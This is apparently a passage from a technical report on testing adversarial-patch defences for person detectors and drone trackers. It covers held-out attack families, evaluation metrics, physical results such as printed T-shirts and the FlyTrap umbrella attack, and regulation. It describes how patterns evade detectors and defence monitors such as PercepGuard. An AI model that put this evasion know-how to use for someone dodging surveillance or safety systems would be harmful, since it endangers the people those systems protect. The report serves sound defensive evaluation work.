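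No published experiment on detectors follows all of the steps below, though most have a precedent in one study or another.

1. Group the available attacks into families by how they make the pattern and what limits they put on it.
2. Before anyone designs the defence, lock several families away for a final test. Write down the patch sizes, positions and detection thresholds at the same time.
3. With the remaining $K$ families, train $K$ detectors, each with a different family left out. Train one more on all $K$. Give every detector the same number of attacked images.
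4. Run each left-out attack from scratch against the detector that trained without it, from several random starts. Also try the patches made against the undefended detector, and keep whichever result is worst for the defence.
5. For each family, report the AP on clean images, the undefended detector's AP under attack and the hardened detector's AP under attack. Add the score with a grey square.
6. When the design is final, run the locked-away families once, re-optimised against the finished detector.

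ImageNet-UA shows why step 4 matters. Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with a standard test of ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise. Scores on that test correlated with scores on the attacks before optimisation, when their adjustable numbers were still random. After optimisation, the attacks behaved more like ℓp attacks. If the tester pastes in an attack without optimising it against the detector, the score may therefore reflect resistance to clutter more than resistance to an adversary.

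Trying the old patches in step 4 helps detect failed optimisation. If an old patch made for another model does more damage than the new one, the search for a patch against the hardened detector failed, and the detector's score against the new patch is not a reliable measure of its robustness.

The main obstacle is computing time. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, so five families would need six runs, or 11 days. Retraining on fixed patches is faster, but re-optimising the attacks is not, since one patch for YOLOv10 took about three and a half hours.

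### Four ways to sum up the results

Let $U_k$ be the undefended detector's AP under attack family $k$, and let $D_k$ be the AP under $k$ of a hardened detector that was not trained on $k$. In both cases, the attacker optimises against the detector being tested. Let $S$ be the hardened detector's AP on attacks from the families it was trained on.

| Score | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AP over unseen families | $M=\frac1K\sum_k D_k$ | Result if every family is equally likely |
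| Worst-family AP | $W=\min_k D_k$ | Result if the attacker knows which family works best |
| Seen–unseen gap | $G=S-M$ | Drop from familiar to unfamiliar attacks |
| Harm count | $H$ = number of families with $D_k<U_k-m$ | Families against which training made the detector worse |

The margin $m$ keeps random variation from counting as harm. Mean AP works for comparing two training methods on the same families, but a high score on one family can hide a very low score on another. An attacker who can try several patterns will use the most effective one, so worst-family AP is a better measure of security. However, it is less reliable because a single unlucky training run can determine it.

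The gap has a flaw that leaving out one family at a time can repair. $S$ and $M$ come from different attacks, so the gap depends on how strong those attacks are as well as on whether the detector has seen them. It is better to keep the attack family fixed and change the training:

$$G_{\text{paired}}=\frac1K\sum_k\big(D_k^{\text{all}}-D_k^{-k}\big)$$

Here $D_k^{\text{all}}$ is the AP under family $k$ of the detector trained on all families, and $D_k^{-k}$ is the AP under the same family of the detector trained without $k$. A paired gap of 20 would mean that AP under a family is, on average, 20 points lower when that family is left out of training.

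### The worst case for each person

Averages over families hide another danger. Suppose that, out of 100 people, one pattern hides numbers 1 to 40 and another hides numbers 31 to 70. Each has an attack success rate of 40%, but 70 people could escape by wearing the right one. With $h_{ik}=1$ if family $k$ hides person $i$ and 0 otherwise, the worst-case rate over $n$ people is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k h_{ik}$$

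This works because each person counts separately. The test should include only people whom the detector finds when no adversarial pattern is present. Otherwise, people the detector would have missed anyway count as successes for the attack.

AP has no such per-image version, because it ranks the boxes from all photographs in a single list. For example, a photograph of one person could be attacked in two ways. Attack A lowers the confidence of the correct box to 0.6. Attack B leaves it at 0.9 but adds a false box at 0.8. For this photograph alone, AP is 100 in both cases, because the correct box ranks first.

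When AP is computed over two photographs, which attack on the first is worse depends on what the detector outputs for the second. If the detector finds the only person in the second photograph with a confidence of 0.7, AP stays at 100 under attack A but falls to 83 under attack B, because B's false box at 0.8 ranks above the box for that person. If the second photograph instead has a correct box at 0.95 and a false one at 0.7, AP is 83 under attack A and 100 under attack B.

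A tester can still compute AP for each attack family over the whole dataset and take the lowest. This corresponds to an attacker who prints one pattern and wears it everywhere, while the worst-case success rate corresponds to one who knows the scene and chooses from several patterns.

### A worked example

Tan and colleagues' retraining experiment doesn't follow the protocol, but its table has enough data to illustrate the calculation if we treat each of the ten patches as a family for now. YOLOv3 retrained on DOEPatch(YY) scored 87.84 on that patch. Its mean score on the other nine was $M=691.05/9=76.78$, so the gap is $87.84-76.78=11.06$ points. Its lowest score among the nine was 62.75, on EmPatch(Y2).

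The table gives the same summary for all six retrained models and, for comparison, the original detector's mean over the same nine patches. The harm count uses no margin.

| Detector and training patch | Own patch | Mean of other nine | Same nine, original detector | Worst of nine | Gap | Harm count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, YY | 87.8 | 76.8 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| YOLOv3, YF | 90.3 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 9.7 | 1 |
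| YOLOv3, YYF | 89.0 | 81.5 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN, YY | 87.5 | 79.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN, YF | 81.1 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 72.7 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, YYF | 82.0 | 84.9 | 71.1 | 78.0 | −2.8 | 0 |

Which YOLOv3 model looks best depends on the score used. The model trained on DOEPatch(YF) leads on its own training patch. Its mean score is nearly four points higher than the YY model's, but its worst score is three points lower. The YYF model has the highest mean and the highest worst score, although its worst score, 63.35, is less than a point above the YY model's.

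The harm count is just as sensitive to the margin. The YY model did worse than the original YOLOv3 on three patches, the most of any model, but each loss was smaller than 3.5 points, the largest difference between Tan and colleagues' two measurements of the original detector. If only losses larger than 3.5 points are counted, the YY model has none, while the YF and YYF models still have one large loss each, on UpcPatch.

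Two of the Faster R-CNN models have a negative gap, as if they resisted unfamiliar patches better than familiar ones. The gap is negative because some of the unfamiliar patches are weak attacks. Faster R-CNN scored above 88 on EmPatch(Y2), NaPatch and UpcPatch before any retraining, and these scores pull up the mean. The familiar patch does better when the measure is the share of lost AP that training recovers. Training on DOEPatch(YF) recovered 74% of the AP that the original detector had lost to that patch, and 61% of the average loss on the other nine.

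All of these scores are optimistic, because nobody re-optimised the patches against the retrained detectors. The mean of 76.8 and the worst score of 62.75 are upper limits on the scores under an adaptive attack. Those scores could be much lower, as they were for the YOLOv5 that Lee and colleagues retrained.

Counting the ten patches as ten families also favors the trained models. If the DOEPatches, the EmPatches and AdvPatch are one family, which the training covered, only TCEGA, NaPatch and UpcPatch are unseen. On those three, the YY model's average gain over the original detector is 2.2 points instead of 15.0, and the YYF model's is 9.2 instead of 22.1.

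However, regrouping raises the YY model's worst unseen score from 62.75 to 66.25, because EmPatch(Y2) now belongs to the family the model was trained on. Reported results should therefore include the lowest score within the seen family too. Otherwise, a broad definition of that family could hide the detector's weakest point.

### Families that are too alike or too weak

An attack with a new name or new settings may still belong to a family used in training. When Tan and colleagues gave YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN equal fixed weights, the resulting patch looked much like EmPatch(F). With weights of 0.05 and 0.95, it resembled EmPatch(Y2). They judged the resemblance by eye, but a defender who trained on the EmPatches and held out these two patches would hardly be testing anything new.

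Braunegg and colleagues kept six of their printed patches for development and 54 for testing, with different photographers for each set. A defence therefore can't score well by memorising particular patches or places. But one optimisation method produced all 60 patches, so the split doesn't test resistance to a new attack family. They also warn that defences trained on known attacks may not work as well against new ones.

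More than half of the patches in APDE are variants of T-SEA or AdvTexture, so a plain mean over patches mostly measures resistance to those two methods. Averaging within each family and then across families removes this bias.

Measuring how similar patches look is of limited help in drawing boundaries between attack families. Zheng and colleagues computed distances between patches and found that the AdvTexture pattern was close to AdvPatch when the target was Faster R-CNN but far from it when the target was YOLOv2. A more direct check would be to train one detector on family A and another on family B, then attack both with B. If both do equally well, holding out B while training on A does not test robustness to an unfamiliar attack.

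A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. UpcPatch leaves the original YOLOv3 at 86.22, so almost any defence will score well against it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAC raised detectors' scores by 12 points against T-SEA and did not raise them against the naturalistic patch GNAP, yet detectors with SAC still scored higher against GNAP (73.47) than against T-SEA (48.79).

Readers can see the problem from the undefended score beside each result. A tester could also include a family in the mean only if it lowers the undefended detector's AP by some minimum amount. But weak families should stay in the harm count. UpcPatch became a useful attack only after YOLOv3 was retrained, so excluding it as weak would have hidden the clearest harm in the experiment.

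The strength of the held-out attacks also matters. Braunegg and colleagues describe earlier work in which an alarm trained on one attack also caught weaker attacks but not stronger ones. If the held-out families are all weaker than the training family, a good result may reflect only their weakness.

### Few families and repeated tuning

For a claim about unseen attacks in general, the sample size is the number of attack families, which is two or three in most studies of detectors. Using thousands of test photographs makes the score for each family more precise but doesn't increase this sample size.

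If a share $q$ of the families that attackers will use can defeat a detector, the chance that it withstands all $n$ held-out families, drawn at random from them, is $(1-q)^n$. This chance is still 5% when $q$ is 63% for three held-out families, or 31% for eight, the number in ImageNet-UA. To rule out a $q$ above 5% with 95% confidence, the detector would have to withstand 59 families.

Average gains are just as uncertain. For the YY model's mean gain of 2.2 points on TCEGA, NaPatch and UpcPatch, a standard 95% interval runs from about −16 to 21. Even this interval is rough, because it assumes that the attacks are a random sample and that the gains are normally distributed. Researchers instead hold out attacks that have public code or that they know well, and attackers have no reason to choose the same way.

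Repeatedly tuning a defence on the held-out families makes it look more robust than it is. If ten versions of a defence are equally robust and their measured scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring version will appear 4.6 points better than it is, on average. This happens even if the designer never trains on the test attacks and only uses the scores to choose a version. PBCAT's settings may have been chosen this way.

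Leaving out one family at a time doesn't prevent this by itself. If the designer adjusts the method after seeing the $K$ scores, every family has influenced the design, even though each detector was trained without one of them. That is why step 2 locks some families away and ImageNet-UA includes eleven spare attacks.

### What a held-out score can support

No finite set of attacks can stand in for unknown ones. The next attacker may use a material or an optimiser that no test includes, and researchers can only hold out families that someone already knows about. A held-out score therefore sets no lower limit on how well the detector will do against a new attack. It also isn't the probability of surviving one, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Even for the families tested, the score isn't guaranteed to hold, since a better search might find a stronger patch.

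The variation bound doesn't fill that gap, because a defender can't compute it for an unknown set of attacks.

Held-out tests can still refute a maker's claim that its detector resists adversarial patterns in general, because one held-out family that hides most people from the detector is a counterexample. They can also show that a training method made the detector worse against some attacks. You can't learn this from scores on the training patches.

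Comparisons between two methods are more reliable than absolute scores because, when both methods face the same re-optimised attacks at the same sizes, much of the uncertainty about attack strength affects them equally. Better results on each of eight quite different families are a good reason to prefer one method, though a ninth family could still reverse the order. A better mean score alone is weaker evidence, as the JPEG attack's effect on the comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training shows.

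Held-out scores also become less informative over time. Once a benchmark's attacks are public, designers can study them without training on them. AdvTexture and AdvCaT were new in 2022 and 2023, for example, but designers of new defences can now account for both. A fair test of a new defence needs attack families that appeared after its design was final or that the testers have kept private.

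## What the fragility means for the security of deployed detectors

An operator who installs a detector at a gate or on a vehicle has to decide how far to trust it. The case for pessimism has three premises:

1. The defender trains and installs the detector before the attack.
2. The attacker chooses a pattern afterwards, with some idea of which ones work.
3. The attacker needs only one pattern that works.

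If all three hold, an average over attack families overstates the protection, and worst-family AP is the better guide. Suppose that five kinds of pattern hide people from a hardened detector in 5, 5, 10, 10 and 70% of cases. The average is 20%, but an attacker who knows which pattern to wear succeeds 70% of the time. If family $k$ has success rate $s_k$ and the attacker picks it with probability $p_k$, the expected success rate is

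$$\sum_k p_k s_k\;\le\;\max_k s_k$$

An attacker who knows the detector can choose the most effective attack against it, while one who picks blindly can expect only the average success rate across attacks. How much the fragility matters for security therefore depends mostly on what the attacker can find out about the detector.

The operator can also retrain the detector after the attacker has printed a pattern, which was made for the old model and can't be changed. Old patches did little against the YOLOv5 that Lee and colleagues retrained. That advantage lasts until the attacker obtains the new weights. The operator may never notice the attack, however, because a successful hiding attack leaves no detection to investigate.

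### What the attacker has to know

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls white-box access a very strong assumption, useful mainly for worst-case testing, and considers black-box attacks the most practical. But an attacker can get close to white-box access by buying the product. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on camera drones, assumes that an attacker buys the same drone and reverse-engineers its model.

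An attacker can also query the model and adjust the pattern based on its outputs. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Someone walking past a security camera doesn't see the detector's outputs, but someone who owns the same kind of camera might.

The attacker can also make a pattern on a public model and hope it works on the deployed one. Tan and colleagues pasted DOEPatch(YY), made on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, into the Inria test images and tested two detectors that the patch did not target. The AP of YOLOv4 fell from 94.60 to 44.05, while that of a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell less, from 90.53 to 71.98. A second patch, made on YOLOv5s, lowered that model's mAP from 93.4 to 54.2. The same patch lowered the mAP of four other YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 models by 29 to 36 points, so not knowing the exact model weakened the attack by at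 most about ten points.

Those results matter because, according to Tan and colleagues, most real systems are retrained versions of such open-source models. They offer no survey to support this, and their tests used the public weights. Retraining on an operator's own data would change the weights and might make the attacks transfer less well.

Attackers who lack a detector's weights are at a much greater disadvantage if the detector was adversarially trained. Clothes that Zhang and colleagues designed on an undefended Faster R-CNN rarely hid people from the ℓ∞-trained version, whereas clothes designed on that version usually did. An adversarially trained detector may therefore be fairly safe from attackers who reuse a pattern made for another detector, but unsafe from those who have its weights. This gives operators a reason to keep the weights private, although that is hard with a product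 anyone can buy.

### What an attempt costs

An attacker can make a physical patch with ordinary equipment, though optimising it can take hours. Tan and colleagues printed their 30 cm square patches on white cotton T-shirts. They chose the colours by printing a palette, photographing it with a phone and keeping the 30 colours that changed least. Xie and colleagues uploaded their designs to an online umbrella-printing service. Clothing with a heater or aluminium film takes more work to make.

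Getting caught may matter far more to an attacker than the price of the materials. If a pattern works on one visit in six and each visit is independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten visits is $1-(5/6)^{10}$, or 84%. Someone who can pass a shop camera repeatedly without consequences benefits from those odds, but an intruder at a guarded fence may have only one attempt, with a 17% chance of success. Attackers with their own copy of the detector avoid this risk because they can test patterns at home and discard those that fail.

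Real attackers may not use optimised patterns. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. People who tried to cheat the identity service ID.me wore masks and wigs, or used deepfakes and pictures of other people. Neither system is a person detector, but the cases suggest that operators of person detectors should test with blankets, umbrellas and large bags as well as adversarial patterns.

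### Why printed patterns often fail

Tan and colleagues filmed their T-shirts in four settings, indoors and outdoors. Each setting had two people of different builds, one of whom wore an adversarial T-shirt. The table gives the percentage of images in which the shirt hid its wearer at 2 to 4 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees. Each figure comes from 160 images.

| Detector | DOEPatch(YY) | DOEPatch(YF) | DOEPatch(YYF) |
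|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 56.87 | 35.00 | 43.75 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.75 | 28.12 | 20.62 |
| YOLOv4 | 30.62 | 25.00 | 21.87 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 21.25 | 13.75 | 16.87 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 15.62 | 8.75 | 6.87 |

None of these detectors had any defence, yet only one shirt hid its wearer from one of them more than half the time. DOEPatch(YF) targets the Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, and in digital tests it did more damage to that detector than DOEPatch(YY) did. In print it worked less often, in 22 images compared with 34 for DOEPatch(YY). That difference could be chance, since images from the same video resemble one another, but even then an attacker can't simply pick the pattern with the best digital score.

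The shirts were even less effective at a distance. Against YOLOv2, the easiest detector to fool, DOEPatch(YY) succeeded in 53% of images at 2 to 4 metres, and none of the three patches had any effect at 8 to 10 metres. In a separate test at 2 metres, it succeeded in 70% of images when the wearer faced the camera and in far fewer when the wearer stood sideways.

The physical tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* support the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames of 30 kinds of patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres. AP rose from 60 to 85 with distance, although people farther away are normally harder to detect. Stronger light also weakened the attacks. Defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

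Simple geometry explains the effect of distance. A pattern of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers

$$p=\frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take a camera with a frame 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, for which $f$ is about 1,660. A 30 cm patch covers 166 pixels at 3 metres and 55 at 9 metres. If the detector then shrinks the frame to 416 pixels across, only 36 and 12 pixels remain. Little of a detailed pattern survives at 12 pixels.

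Someone who walks towards a camera from far away would therefore probably be detected before the shirt starts to work. Video makes the attack harder still. If a shirt hides its wearer in 57% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row is $0.57^{10}$, or about 0.4%. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but occasional success is not enough against a system that also uses earlier frames.

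These limits apply more to small patches than to adversarial patterns in general. A texture over the whole outfit covers more pixels and works from more angles. At 95% success per frame, the same calculation gives a 60% chance of staying hidden for ten frames. A camera above a doorway also films people at the distances where the T-shirts worked best.

### Where physical attacks have worked

The most relevant evidence that deployed detectors are at risk comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose adversarial clothing defeated an adversarially trained detector when people wore it in front of a camera. However, they tested the clothing on only two people and had access to the detector's weights.

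FlyTrap, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, shows that an attack can work on products whose models the attacker has never seen. It targets drones that follow a person, and it attacks the tracker rather than a detector alone. A single-object tracker receives one picture of its target and looks for that target in every new frame. The drone flies to keep the tracker's bounding box centred and the same size.

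The attacker opens an umbrella whose printed pattern makes the tracker draw too small a box. The drone reacts as if the person were moving away, and comes closer. A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $fH/d$ pixels tall. If the umbrella shrinks the box to a fraction $r$ of that height, the drone stops at a distance $d'$ where the box is back at its original size:

$$r\,\frac{fH}{d'}=\frac{fH}{d}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d'=r\,d$$

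A bounding box half the proper height would bring a drone from 12 metres away to 6. Xie and colleagues also designed patterns that shrink the box further as the drone approaches, so that the drone keeps moving closer.

Three commercial drones flew ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow people at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. With only ten flights per drone, these rates are uncertain, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

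Only one of the printed designs worked on these drones. The failure of the others suggests that opening an umbrella was not enough by itself. Xie and colleagues had made the successful design on the open-source tracker MixFormer, without the feature that keeps drawing the drone closer. The design looks like a small standing person, which may be why it transferred. On open-source trackers, the patterns that drew drones closest also transferred worst. These results support the view that not knowing the model hinders attackers, but they also show that it doesn't reliably stop them.

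An attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance either. Xie and colleagues scored how far and how reliably the patterns shrank the bounding box in recorded video. With familiar people and places, the patterns averaged 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for printed photographs of the person being followed. When both the person and the place were new, the patterns averaged 34.0% and the photographs 12.6%.

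They also used open-source trackers to test three defences that check for inconsistent behaviour. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the bounding box's movement over ten frames doesn't resemble a pedestrian's. It did so in 60.7% of cases against the ordinary attack, but in only 2.8% once the attacker optimised the pattern to imitate normal movement. VisionGuard, which checks the drone's motion, missed the attack at every threshold they tried, though this test used a single simulated attack flight.

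The remaining defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and with the person's pose. It still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases after the attacker adapted the pattern, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fooling the separate detector in every frame. This is only a partial success, because an ordinary umbrella triggered an alarm in 66.3% of cases.

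FlyTrap shows that printed patterns can cause physical damage through products already on sale, but these results do not show how an adversarially trained detector would perform. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training method for single-object trackers, and they did not test the adapted patterns against the commercial drones.

The evidence from vehicles is much weaker. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration in which Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past a camera from Flock, a maker of licence-plate readers. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, and that his software had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. TechSpot reports no independent test of either claim, and Donut Media had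 not yet released its video. The article gives no success rates and does not mention any adversarially trained detector.

### What an operator can do

An operator can start by asking the supplier which attack families the detector was tested against, whether the attacker adapted to the detector, and what distances and angles the tests covered. A headline figure means little without this information. PercepGuard's developers reported that it caught about 99% of attacks, but Xie and colleagues got past it almost every time with a pattern designed to evade it. The supplier should report the worst result as well as the average, and name the attack families it left out of training.

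Such a statement goes out of date. NIST notes that researchers have often published defences after testing them against weak attacks, only for stronger attacks to break them. It cites one team that broke 13 published defences by adapting the attack to each. New attack families and changes to the camera or the model are all reasons to test again. NIST warns that compressing a model to low-precision numbers, which is common on small devices, can introduce further weaknesses. The test should therefore use the version that runs on the camera, not the full-precision original.

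Retraining on a wider range of patches helped the patch finders that Zheng and colleagues tested, even against attacks outside the training set. But retraining made Tan and colleagues' YOLOv3 worse against UpcPatch, so operators need to test a detector again after every round of retraining, since earlier scores apply only to the old weights. They should also keep old attacks in both the training and test sets, because YOLOv10 did worse against old patches once they were removed from its training data.

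A second sensor can force an attacker to fool both, depending on how the detector combines their data. NIST warns that models that combine several types of data are not automatically more robust, and that attacking one type can be enough to compromise the whole model. An attacker can also use a single garment against visible-light and thermal sensors at once. Adversarial training requires more computation as the number of combinations of data types grows.

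Keeping the sensors separate and raising an alarm if either detects a person may therefore be safer than merging their data. If a pattern hides someone from one sensor 60% of the time and from the other 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, both miss the person 12% of the time. An attack designed for both sensors would break that independence. The rule also passes on false alarms from both sensors. It is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain because there is little direct evidence that a second sensor protects a hardened detector against printed patterns.

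Operators have the most control over what happens after a missed detection. A drone can keep a minimum distance regardless of its tracker's output. A security system can keep low-confidence boxes for several frames before discarding them, and a locked door can stay locked even if the camera detects nobody. FlyTrap offers a hint that such checks work. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lightest drones crashed because they lack the DJI Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking, although the Mini 4 Pro also started six times as far away, which weakens the comparison.

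Human review gives limited protection when a detector misses a person completely. In the phishing system that NIST describes, analysts review the cases that the model marks as uncertain, but a complete miss produces no case to review. Reviewers would need another trigger, such as movement with no matching detection, or an alarm from a certified defence if the adversarial pattern is within the defence's stated limits.

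### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy comes closest to asking for tests on unseen attacks. It says that a defence's value depends on how well it resists both existing and unforeseen attacks, and that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, using strong adaptive attacks. It describes adversarial training as one of three promising approaches, along with formal verification and randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input. But it does not specify which families of attack to test, what result counts as a pass or when to test again, and it deliberately does not cover how organisations should decide whether to use a system. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance, so it does not require any tests.

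Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. Technical measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which supports retesting them as new attacks appear, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness.

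The article does not require tests on unseen attacks, though a regulator could expect them because the duty of resilience does not distinguish between known and unknown attacks. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but they do not have to declare a score under attack, so a provider could apparently comply by reporting AP on clean images. The article only requires the Commission to encourage the development of methods for measuring robustness.

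These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems embedded in products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.
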